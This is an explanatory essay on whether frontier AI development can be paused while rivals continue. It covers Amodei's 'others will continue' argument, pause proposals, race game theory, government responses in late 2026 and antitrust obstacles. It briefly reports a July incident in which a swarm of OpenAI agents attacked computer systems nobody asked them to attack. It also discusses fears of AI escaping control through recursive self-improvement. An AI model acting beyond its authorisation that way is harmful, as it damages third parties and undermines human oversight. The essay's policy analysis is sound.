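# Whether AI research can be stopped while others continue, and the case for open research under good governance

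## The argument that others will continue, and what it claims

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable general AI models. The term "frontier AI" covers both these models and the work of building them. Training and running the models takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, and therefore many specialised chips. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and, more recently, legislators have called on developers to stop or slow this work, fearing that people will lose control of the models or use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons. A common reply is that no company or country can stop AI research by stopping its own, because others will carry on. People who give this reply often add that the research should continue in the open, under fair, democratic and uncorrupt governance. Their opponents hold that developers need to hold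 back and can do so, either alone or by agreement.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading American developer Anthropic, gives one of the fullest statements of this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation, and that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He applies the same reasoning to countries. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped together, he argues, authoritarian countries would keep going. He does not see how anyone could persuade them to stop, because the technology has enormous economic and military value and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a promise.

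### The premises, and two that are missing

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Several actors, whether companies or countries, can do the research.
2. If one of them stops, the others go on.
3. So one actor's stop changes who gets there, and not whether anyone does.
4. It matters who gets there.
5. So a responsible actor should continue, in the open and under good governance.

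People who make this argument use "there" to mean different high levels of AI capability. Some mean AI that can do most human work, and others mean superintelligence, which is AI that surpasses people in nearly every kind of thinking.

The inference to step 3 is slightly too strong. If the others arrive later than the actor that stopped would have, stopping has gained some time, and Amodei allows for this by writing "nearly". How useful that time is depends on how long it lasts and what people do with it.

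The premise that it matters who gets there also gives a reason to continue only to a developer that is in fact more careful than those who would take its place, and developers who each believe this of themselves cannot all be right. Continuing has a drawback as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends setting an example that other companies feel pressure to match, but he grants that the example works best from the front of the field and that being in front speeds up everyone else.

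Even if a reader accepts all of this, the conclusion depends on a further claim, that no agreement can bind the others. What rivals do when one actor stops alone is poor evidence of what they would do under an agreement in which each stops only if the others do. A rival that races because it fears losing might gladly stop once that fear is gone, while one that races for the gains from winning might sign and cheat. Amodei does argue that an agreement would not hold, when he points to the lack of any means of enforcement. The evidence for or against that claim concerns treaties, chips and inspections, and counting the companies that can train a large model does not settle it.

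The argument also depends on governance achieving what a stop cannot, which comes close to contradicting its own premise. If no authority can make the others stop, it is hard to see which authority can make them do their research well. A developer that accepts restrictive rules while its rivals refuse them loses ground, much as it would if it halted. But rules usually slow a developer less than a halt does, so fewer actors will refuse them, and a state can enforce them at home without asking anyone abroad. In January Amodei sketched a plan along these lines, which involved denying authoritarian states chips and chip-making equipment, using the time gained to build more carefully, and putting companies in democracies under a common legal framework. That may be workable, but someone has to show it, and part of the design was still missing in 2023. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*,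 published that year, said that people around the world should "democratically decide" the bounds within which AI systems operate, but that the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

Open research means publishing methods, data, code or results so that others can check and reuse them. The argument that others will continue does not by itself support this, because an actor convinced that it matters who gets there first has an obvious motive to keep its methods from the rivals it fears. Amodei accepts the first four steps and wants export controls on chips, and the publication he praises is of safety techniques. A case for openness therefore needs other grounds, such as the value of outside checking or the danger of leaving so much power with a few companies.

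### From relinquishment to the pause letter

The dispute is older than current AI. Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in a widely noticed *Wired* essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. The only realistic way out he saw was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. He thought that verifying compliance would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

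Joy dated his unease to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who later wrote one of the best-known rebuttals. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. The present argument likewise moves from "nobody can prevent it" to "so let us govern it". A founder of the transhumanist magazine *Extropy* also replied to Joy, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, and dismissed global relinquishment as "obviously unrealistic". Because Joy had asked the whole world to hold back, his critics had to argue that a worldwide agreement was out of reach, not just that others would go on if one country stopped. Amodei read Joy's essay when it appeared and admires its foresight, but he too rejects giving up whole areas of technology.

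In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its latest model, about a week before. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no pause followed.

The best-known objection concerned who would comply. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a debate on pausing held later that year, reports the argument that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so under an unenforced pause they would lose their position and nothing would be gained. The same applies to America if China does not join. In her contribution to the debate, *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose predicted that training would move to countries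 outside the pause, along with the researchers least concerned with safety. An enforced pause among all the main actors would address much of this objection, but it would not by itself address another that Alexander reports, the worry about a "compute overhang". Chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ends developers may make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made in small, more manageable steps.

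In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalled that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world, and he compared studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models teach researchers a great deal, so by his own account this objection to the letter no longer applies.

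### What would stop, for how long, and for whom

Much of the quarrel over the letter arose because people used one word with several meanings. A stop ends a line of work, a pause suspends it for a time or until some condition holds, and a ban is a stop imposed by law. Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and Amodei insists that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. In the table below, the first four proposals follow *Pause For Thought* and the last follows Amodei. A "lead" is the time a follower needs, at its present speed, to match the leader's current capabilities.

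| Proposal | What ends or slows | For how long | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause, as in the 2023 letter | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI companies |
| Surgical pause | Frontier training, shortly before AI becomes dangerous | A little less than the leader's lead | A single leading company could do it |
| Regulatory pause | New frontier models | Until a regulator is in place | Participating governments, which restrict chip exports to the rest |
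| Total stop | Progress towards more capable AI | Decades at most, in Alexander's estimate | Every country able to do the work |
| Pacing | The growth of capabilities, while training goes on | While safety work needs time to catch up | One company at first, others by agreement |

The claim that others will continue is a serious objection to a total stop. The surgical pause already allows for it, since the leader pauses only as long as its lead lasts, though the leader may misjudge both how large its lead is and when the danger arises.

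People also confuse who a restraint would bind. It can cover one company or country acting whatever the others do, which makes it unilateral, or a coalition such as the democracies, or everyone able to do the work. Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual, enforceable pause with China and an opponent keeps answering that a unilateral pause would give China the lead. Campaigners' own statements match the supporter's position. The group Pause AI says it is primarily asking for an international pause under a treaty that China signs too, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the aim is not for one country to stop research and fall behind. The dialogue's remark that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause is roughly right, though some people want a pause to begin before any agreement exists, as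 a way of getting one.

The last confusion is between all AI research and frontier training. Participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed that a workable pause would cover only models above some threshold of training compute, and would leave smaller models and new uses of existing ones alone. The premise that several actors can do the research is plainly true of AI research as a whole, much of which needs only modest equipment. Far fewer actors could continue frontier training, because it needs concentrations of chips that few organisations own and that governments can find. Their number may grow as training methods become more efficient and chips improve, and Alexander expects that people will eventually be able to train today's leading systems on ordinary machines. On that view, more actors will be able to continue each year, and controls based on compute can only delay this.

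### "Infeasible" and "undesirable"

A reader of Belrose's essay asked her whether she opposed limits on large models because she thought them impossible or because she did not want them. The question is also useful for anyone who says that AI research cannot stop, because the two positions need different evidence. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

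None of these reasons shows that a stop is infeasible. The argument for that is in the January essay's remarks on the simple recipe, the money and the missing enforcement. The worry about authoritarian states assumes that they would continue, so it is an objection only to a stop that they do not join. The benefits of AI are a reason against even a stop that every country joins, though a stronger one against a lasting ban than against a short pause. The belief that AI can be built safely, if correct, removes the main motive for stopping. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, separates the reasons in a similar way in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He would like Amodei to say outright whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would still oppose it, in which case they disagree about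 benefits and safety, not about China.

Amodei's promise to stop is also hard to reconcile with the simple form of the argument. If others will continue regardless, a stop by Anthropic would change only who builds the unsafe system, yet Amodei says Anthropic would stop anyway. So he does not treat the fact that others will continue as a sufficient reason for Anthropic to continue. For him, it is a reason only when combined with his confidence that a careful developer can succeed.

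Amodei's view of what is feasible has also changed. In January he called the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing" the technology untenable and allowed for a slight moderation at most. By September he was writing that developers must slow down. One cause was an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The other was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with less and less human work. This ranges from using models to filter data and make calculations on chips more efficient, which developers have done for years, to a model building its successor without any human involvement. Amodei thinks that the process, left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. It also makes the premise about who gets there more important, because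 a developer whose models speed up its own research may pull further ahead. His change of mind does not refute his claim that a full stop is infeasible, but it suggests treating such claims as judgements about a particular moment.

Other people think a stop is desirable but doubt that it can be achieved. Holden Karnofsky, a long-standing funder and analyst of AI safety work, wrote in *We're Not Ready* that if it were up to him the world would pause now, but that he was less certain about a partial pause. Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe report that many people in AI safety, business and politics think a stop would be great but infeasible, so they advocate milder measures and avoid saying anything that sounds extreme. If enough people do this, they help make a stop infeasible, because politicians never hear how many people would welcome one.

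### Positions in late 2026

By the beginning of December 2026, the heads of the two leading American developers wanted to keep building AI, but within limits. Amodei favoured pacing, under a three-step plan and a proposed law. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which could rise as safety measures improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they wrote in a post that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. But Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes the same post as calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wanted a pause first and talks afterwards. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We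 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. If China proved determined to race regardless, he thought development should resume, but as slowly as possible without losing. In September, legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced bills to prohibit superintelligence. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejected pacing altogether. He compared the developers to someone driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car rather than slow down.

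## Why each developer expects the others to go on

People who predict that other developers will continue usually point to incentives. They argue that a developer that stops loses ground to its rivals, so no developer will stop. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this reasoning holds.

### A game for two developers

Suppose two developers each choose between racing towards more capable AI and stopping. If both stop, each gets a payoff of 6. If only one races and there is no catastrophe, the racer gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, again without a catastrophe, competition reduces the gains and each gets 4. A catastrophe lowers each developer's payoff by D, and its probability is p if one developer races and q if both do. The average payoffs are therefore 10 − pD for a lone racer, 2 − pD for a developer that stops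 while the other races, and 4 − qD for each developer if both race.

These numbers are only an illustration. The table sets D at 20, twice the largest gain, and gives a developer's average payoff at three levels of danger.

| Probability of catastrophe | Both stop | Race while the other stops | Stop while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.10, q = 0.15 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| p = 0.30, q = 0.35 | 6 | 4 | −4 | −3 |
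| p = 0.30, q = 0.45 | 6 | 4 | −4 | −5 |

In the top row, a developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the other stops, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is what most people mean when they say that nobody can risk stopping.

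In the middle row, a developer's best choice depends on its rival. Stopping is better if the rival stops (6 against 4), and racing is better if the rival races (−3 against −4). This is an assurance game, in which neither developer wants to break a joint stop but neither wants to stop alone. In the bottom row, stopping is better even if the rival races (−4 against −5), because the danger a developer would add by joining the race outweighs what it would gain.

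These results come from two comparisons. If a rival stops, a developer's choice depends on the overall danger, and racing is better when 10 − pD is more than 6, which at D = 20 means p is below 0.20. If the rival races, the choice depends on how much danger a second racer adds, and racing is better when 4 − qD is more than 2 − pD, which means q exceeds p by less than 0.10. In another possible case, with p at 0.10 and q at 0.25, each developer wants to race if the other stops and to stop if the other races. This is the game of chicken, in which a player gains by convincing the other that it will never give way, so a developer's announcement that it will go on regardless is weak evidence of what it would do.

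People who disagree about whether a stop is feasible may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. Someone who puts the danger of a lone racer at 10 per cent will expect rivals to race even against a developer that stops, while someone who puts it at 30 per cent will think rivals could be persuaded not to. But developers act on their own estimates of the danger, so an observer who is sure that AI is very dangerous may wrongly expect a less worried rival to hold back. In the middle row, one optimist is enough to start a race, because a developer that believes p is 0.10 will race whatever the other does, and the other's best reply is then to race too.

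The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If D were 200, as it might be for someone who expects a catastrophe to kill everybody, a developer whose rival stops would do better to stop too once p rose above 2 per cent. The payoffs are also based on both developers preferring a joint stop to a joint race, an assumption not everyone shares. Someone who expects great benefits from AI and hardly any danger would prefer the joint race, and would go on whether or not anyone else did.

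*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race however large the shared disaster is. Economists usually expect a rational competitor to wait when an investment is irreversible and may fail badly, but a big advantage for whoever comes first reduces the value of waiting. A simple version of this result appears in the two-player game when a second racer adds nothing to the danger, so that q equals p. A developer facing a racing rival then bears the same expected loss whether it races or stops. The loss cancels out, and racing gives 4 against 2 for stopping, for any value of D. Neither developer would therefore stop alone, but each would rather stop if the other did, provided p is above 0.20, so a joint stop remains possible.

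### How a narrow lead reduces safety

The two-player game takes p and q as fixed, so it cannot explain why a second racer should add to the danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) propose in *Racing to the Precipice* that teams afraid of losing skimp on safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

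If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ, and that the level of enmity between them is e. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. It can also cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and overtake, which is worth about s − Δ. Overtaking is better when s is greater than Δ/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to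 0.6. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

More teams increase the danger because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. The next table gives the model's probability of disaster for μ = 1, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Number of teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities, not even their own | Teams know all capabilities |
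|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% |

*Racing to the precipice* reports that, surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. If a team knows nothing about anyone's capability, cutting safety only modestly improves its chance of winning. But once the teams can see that the race is close, the runner-up knows that a small cut in safety will put it ahead, so the leader has to cut first. This result applies to knowledge of rivals' capabilities, not to the sharing of safety methods. According to the abstract, extra teams and extra enmity do the most harm when risk-taking matters more than skill. In the model, this happens when μ is small, which keeps the teams' capabilities close together.

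The model is much simpler than real AI development. Its teams cannot stop, negotiate or sign an agreement, and no government sets a minimum level of safety. The teams know exactly how much danger each cut in safety brings, whereas real developers disagree about this. One team's safety research does not help another, and a team that is behind cannot copy the leader. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, notes that giving every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster also assumes that the disaster harms all firms equally.

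Pressure from customers may not be enough to restrain developers either. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, a French report on the slowdown, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. That is plausible for faults that users meet every day, but much less so for a rare disaster that gives no warning in ordinary use.

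### Whether it is an arms race

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, argues that people too readily describe the situation as an arms race, and compares three games. In the arms race, a player gives up 1 to build weapons, and a player who has more of them than the other takes everything the other owns, worth 10. In a single round, building is better whatever the other player does. In her "suicide race", everyone loses everything if anyone builds, so a player has no reason to build just because the other might. In the third game, which lies between these two, there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone loses everything if anyone builds, and otherwise the rules of the arms race apply. Building alone is then worth −1 on average, against 0 if nobody builds. If both build they get −6 each, while a player who holds back against a builder gets −10. Each player therefore wants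 to do whatever the other does, as in the assurance game.

With the numbers Grace uses in her third game, a player facing another who holds back does better by building as long as the chance of doom is below 45 per cent. Above that, the game stops being an arms race. She reports that the median machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, which is well below the threshold. But she also points out that human extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If doom is counted as a loss of 100 for each player instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent, in the middle of the surveyed range. Her conclusion that we may not be in an arms race therefore holds, but it remains possible that we are.

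In a more complicated model, Grace lets each player divide its effort between safety and capabilities, and in one case her advice is counterintuitive. Unaligned AI, whose goals do not match what its makers want, has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre outcome. The opponent puts everything into capabilities and would use a victory somewhat less well than you would. If you put everything into safety, your chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to zero. Full investment in safety is still the best choice, because half of your safety work also benefits the opponent, and a fairly safe victory for the opponent is better than an unsafe one for you. This result depends heavily on how much the opponent benefits from your safety work. If it ignored that work or never saw it, it would benefit less, and racing could then be the better choice.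 Grace says that the models are flawed and claims only that the answer is sensitive to such details.

She also questions the idea that coordination always means resisting a temptation to cheat. People don't need a treaty to avoid eating sand, for example, because almost nobody wants to eat it. If AI is bad for whoever builds it, she argues, spreading good information could achieve much of what people expect from a global agreement. This argument is persuasive for a system that would very probably kill its makers, but less so for systems that earn a great deal of money and carry a risk on which informed people disagree.

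Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman apply similar reasoning to states in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. A state races because it believes superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power. A rival that shares this belief has reason to sabotage or attack the leader before it succeeds, and a system powerful enough to overcome every rival may be beyond its makers' control. The belief that motivates the race therefore also makes it dangerous, which gives both states an interest in an agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. It argues that racing sacrifices safety for speed, that the gains from winning may be smaller than people think, and that racing is therefore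 not in a racer's own interest.

All these arguments work only if the rivals see the danger. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine when self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises their two-player model, which depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists. The model has four possible outcomes: both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will exploit them, or the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it expects greater harm from a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. A large advantage for the winner shrinks the range in which an agreement is rational more than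 any other factor does.

### What developers and governments have done

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that makes its restraint depend on its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Until February 2026, the policy also included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. When the company dropped the pledge, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* follows a similar rule, with little room for caution when its lead is narrow.

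Developers have nevertheless held back somewhat. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He acknowledged that smaller-scale research had continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had also slowed its internal work, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

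Critics doubt how much this amounts to. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. It adds that the delay also appears in Anthropic's October prospectus, which warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. The author infers that some delay occurred, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. If so, the simplest form of the prisoner's dilemma does not describe Anthropic, because a company in that position would not slow down at all. But a delay of weeks is far from a stop, and it is consistent with a leader using part of its lead for safety. An earlier Anthropic pledge, which the same author discussed in June, applied only if every rival did the same. A player in an assurance game would behave this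 way, though the author thought the company would never have to keep the pledge.

Governments had to respond to a proposal Amodei made in September. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he asked for slower AI development, but also for tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

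President Trump refused. He called the idea that AI will take over the world a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. РБК-Україна's *Китай слідом за Трампом не підтримує сповільнення розвитку ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, says that he also compared giving up AI development to killing the goose that lays the golden eggs, and said that the United States must not lose the race to Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies should be accountable for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium.

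These answers mix the fear of losing with the attraction of AI itself. Only the fear of losing fits the claim that the race is a trap everyone would like to escape, and American officials express that fear. The New Indian Express quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". In the two-player game, such a belief lowers the payoff for being left behind. If that payoff is −5 instead of 2 before any catastrophe, a developer whose rival races does better to race too, even at the highest level of danger in the table, though it would still prefer that both stop.

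Beijing also said no, though it did not deny the danger. According to the Ukrainian report, which relays NBC News, the Foreign Ministry said that AI development was a general trend that could not be stopped, and called for international cooperation on its risks. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper sound global governance. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports his remarks and the views of experts who see the slowdown calls as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of them, the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down and that all of them wanted the others to do so. Yet The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* reports that in June Premier Li Qiang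 had himself warned of "losing control" of technology if governance failed to keep pace. He called for regulation and did not propose a halt.

Chinese experts replied in more detail at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the South China Morning Post's report of their remarks, published the next day. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hinder it over one concern or another. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He cited civil aviation as a model because it combines strict safety rules with continuing innovation.

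The disagreement is narrower than the headlines suggest. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which overlaps with Amodei's wish to limit AI systems that build their successors. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that the panellists also saw room for cooperation through the dialogue on AI risks and the AI incident-reporting system that the two governments announced after their September summit. The status of both was unclear by December. The speakers in Hong Kong are influential experts who advise the government but do not decide for it, so their remarks do not establish what Beijing would accept in a negotiation.

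The public record therefore supports the prediction that neither country will stop alone or slow down at an American company's request. It is weaker evidence about whether they would accept an agreement on equal terms, because the September proposal combined a slower pace with measures to keep China behind.

### When rivals agree to slow down

The models omit antitrust law, which is an obstacle for companies that want to escape the race together. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a pact to develop AI more slowly can look like such an agreement. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits on pace. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his proposal within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).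 Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin its own safety work.

Six days later, on 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they accuse the companies of a deal that makes paid subscriptions worth less. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. It also cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down alone.

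American law lets a company stop alone, but in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a company that stops while its rival races does worse than if it had kept going. A joint stop would leave both developers better off, but agreeing to one is legally risky. Such an agreement would not necessarily break the law, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, finds that existing exemptions, including one for joint research, give only partial protection. Federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors would have helped, but the outgoing Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024, and according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies had issued no replacement by the summer of 2026.

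Antitrust lawyers disagree about such agreements. Clubic reports that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies weakened their case by speaking of slowing down, because economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He suggests that if the companies had worked on common safety protocols instead, any delay would have been only a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues instead that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition.

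Clubic also recalls that the European Commission fined carmakers roughly a billion dollars because they had worked together on cleaner technology and then agreed not to cut emissions more than the law required. The case is a warning against agreements that limit safety improvements, which a pacing agreement would aim to promote. But it also shows that cooperation begun for a public purpose can end in a cartel. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting a pretext for a cartel. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Legislation could remove much of the legal risk by imposing the slower pace itself, so that the companies would not need to agree on one.

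### Whether the expectation fulfils itself

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better to race whatever it expects its rival to do, but in an assurance game that expectation can decide the outcome. With the payoffs in the middle row of the first table, a developer does better to stop if it thinks the chance that the other will stop is above one in three. If the danger is slightly lower, with p at 0.21 and q at 0.26, that chance has to exceed five in six. The closer the situation is to a prisoner's dilemma, the more trust a joint stop needs, and the more damage influential people do by repeating that the others will never stop.

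A developer's conduct also affects what its rivals expect. *Against racing to AGI* argues that when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race, so the racer helps to create the rival it fears. Amodei grants that being in front speeds up everyone else, and Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the example Anthropic sets from the front is too poor to justify speeding up the others. The September exchanges fit this pattern. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down, while Ma Jihua was sure that the American companies would not stop.

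Mutual suspicion does not fully explain why AI development continues, however. Gao Wen's reason for going on was the value of development, and the benefits Trump called golden eggs would be just as valuable if China stopped. People with such reasons may change their minds about the danger, but reassurance about the other side's intentions will not persuade them to stop.

A developer or a government can learn something about its rival by offering to stop only if the rival does. The offer carries little risk, because whoever makes it can continue as before if the rival refuses. Both sides would gain from accepting in either the prisoner's dilemma or the assurance game, provided each could check that the other complied. A refusal would suggest either that the rival prefers the race or that it does not trust the offer. Amodei's September plan was a poor test of a rival's intentions because it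 included an attempt at coordination with China that could go as far as a full pause, but also called for the United States to widen its lead at the same time.

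## What changes when one company or country stops

Even if others continue, the effect of the leader stopping depends on how far behind they are and how fast they would move without it. Researchers have estimated both, so we can work out roughly how long a stop would delay the most advanced AI and how much of its lead the leader would lose.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose the leader is L months ahead of a follower and both normally advance at the same speed. Once the leader stops, the follower advances at r times its usual speed. If r is 1, the follower does not need the leader, and if r is 0.5, it loses half its speed. The follower takes L/r months to reach the point where the leader stopped. Until then, the world's most capable AI does not improve unless the leader resumes.

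If the leader instead slows to a fraction f of its usual speed, the gap shrinks by r − f months each month, and the follower catches up after L/(r − f) months. If r is no greater than f, the follower never catches up. The table uses leads of seven months, roughly America's lead over China, and two months, which is realistic for a company with a close rival.

| What the leader does | Follower's speed (r) | Months to draw level, lead of 7 | Months to draw level, lead of 2 |
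|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Stops | 0.5 | 14 | 4 |
| Slows to 0.7 | 1 | 23 | 7 |
| Slows to 0.7 | 0.85 | 47 | 13 |

Much of the apparently large advantage of slowing down over stopping comes from using up the same lead more gradually. A leader that works at 0.7 of its usual speed for 23 months delays the frontier by 0.3 of a month each month, or seven months in all, the same delay as if it had stopped for seven months. When r is 1, each month of delay uses up a month of lead either way. When r is 0.85, working at the same reduced speed delays the frontier by 14 months before the follower draws level, so each month of lead gives two months of delay.

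This affects how much a country can slow down without losing its lead. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's argument, from his September essay, that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. That is exactly right when r is 1. If Chinese developers also slow down, because they have less American work to learn from, democracies can slow down by more than their lead before losing it.

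The value of r matters even more in a permanent stop. With a seven-month lead and r at 1, the leader delays the frontier by only seven months, however long it stays stopped. If r stayed at 0.5, the delay would keep growing. Two years after the stop, the follower would be only five months past the point where the leader stopped, and the frontier would be 19 months behind where it would otherwise have been.

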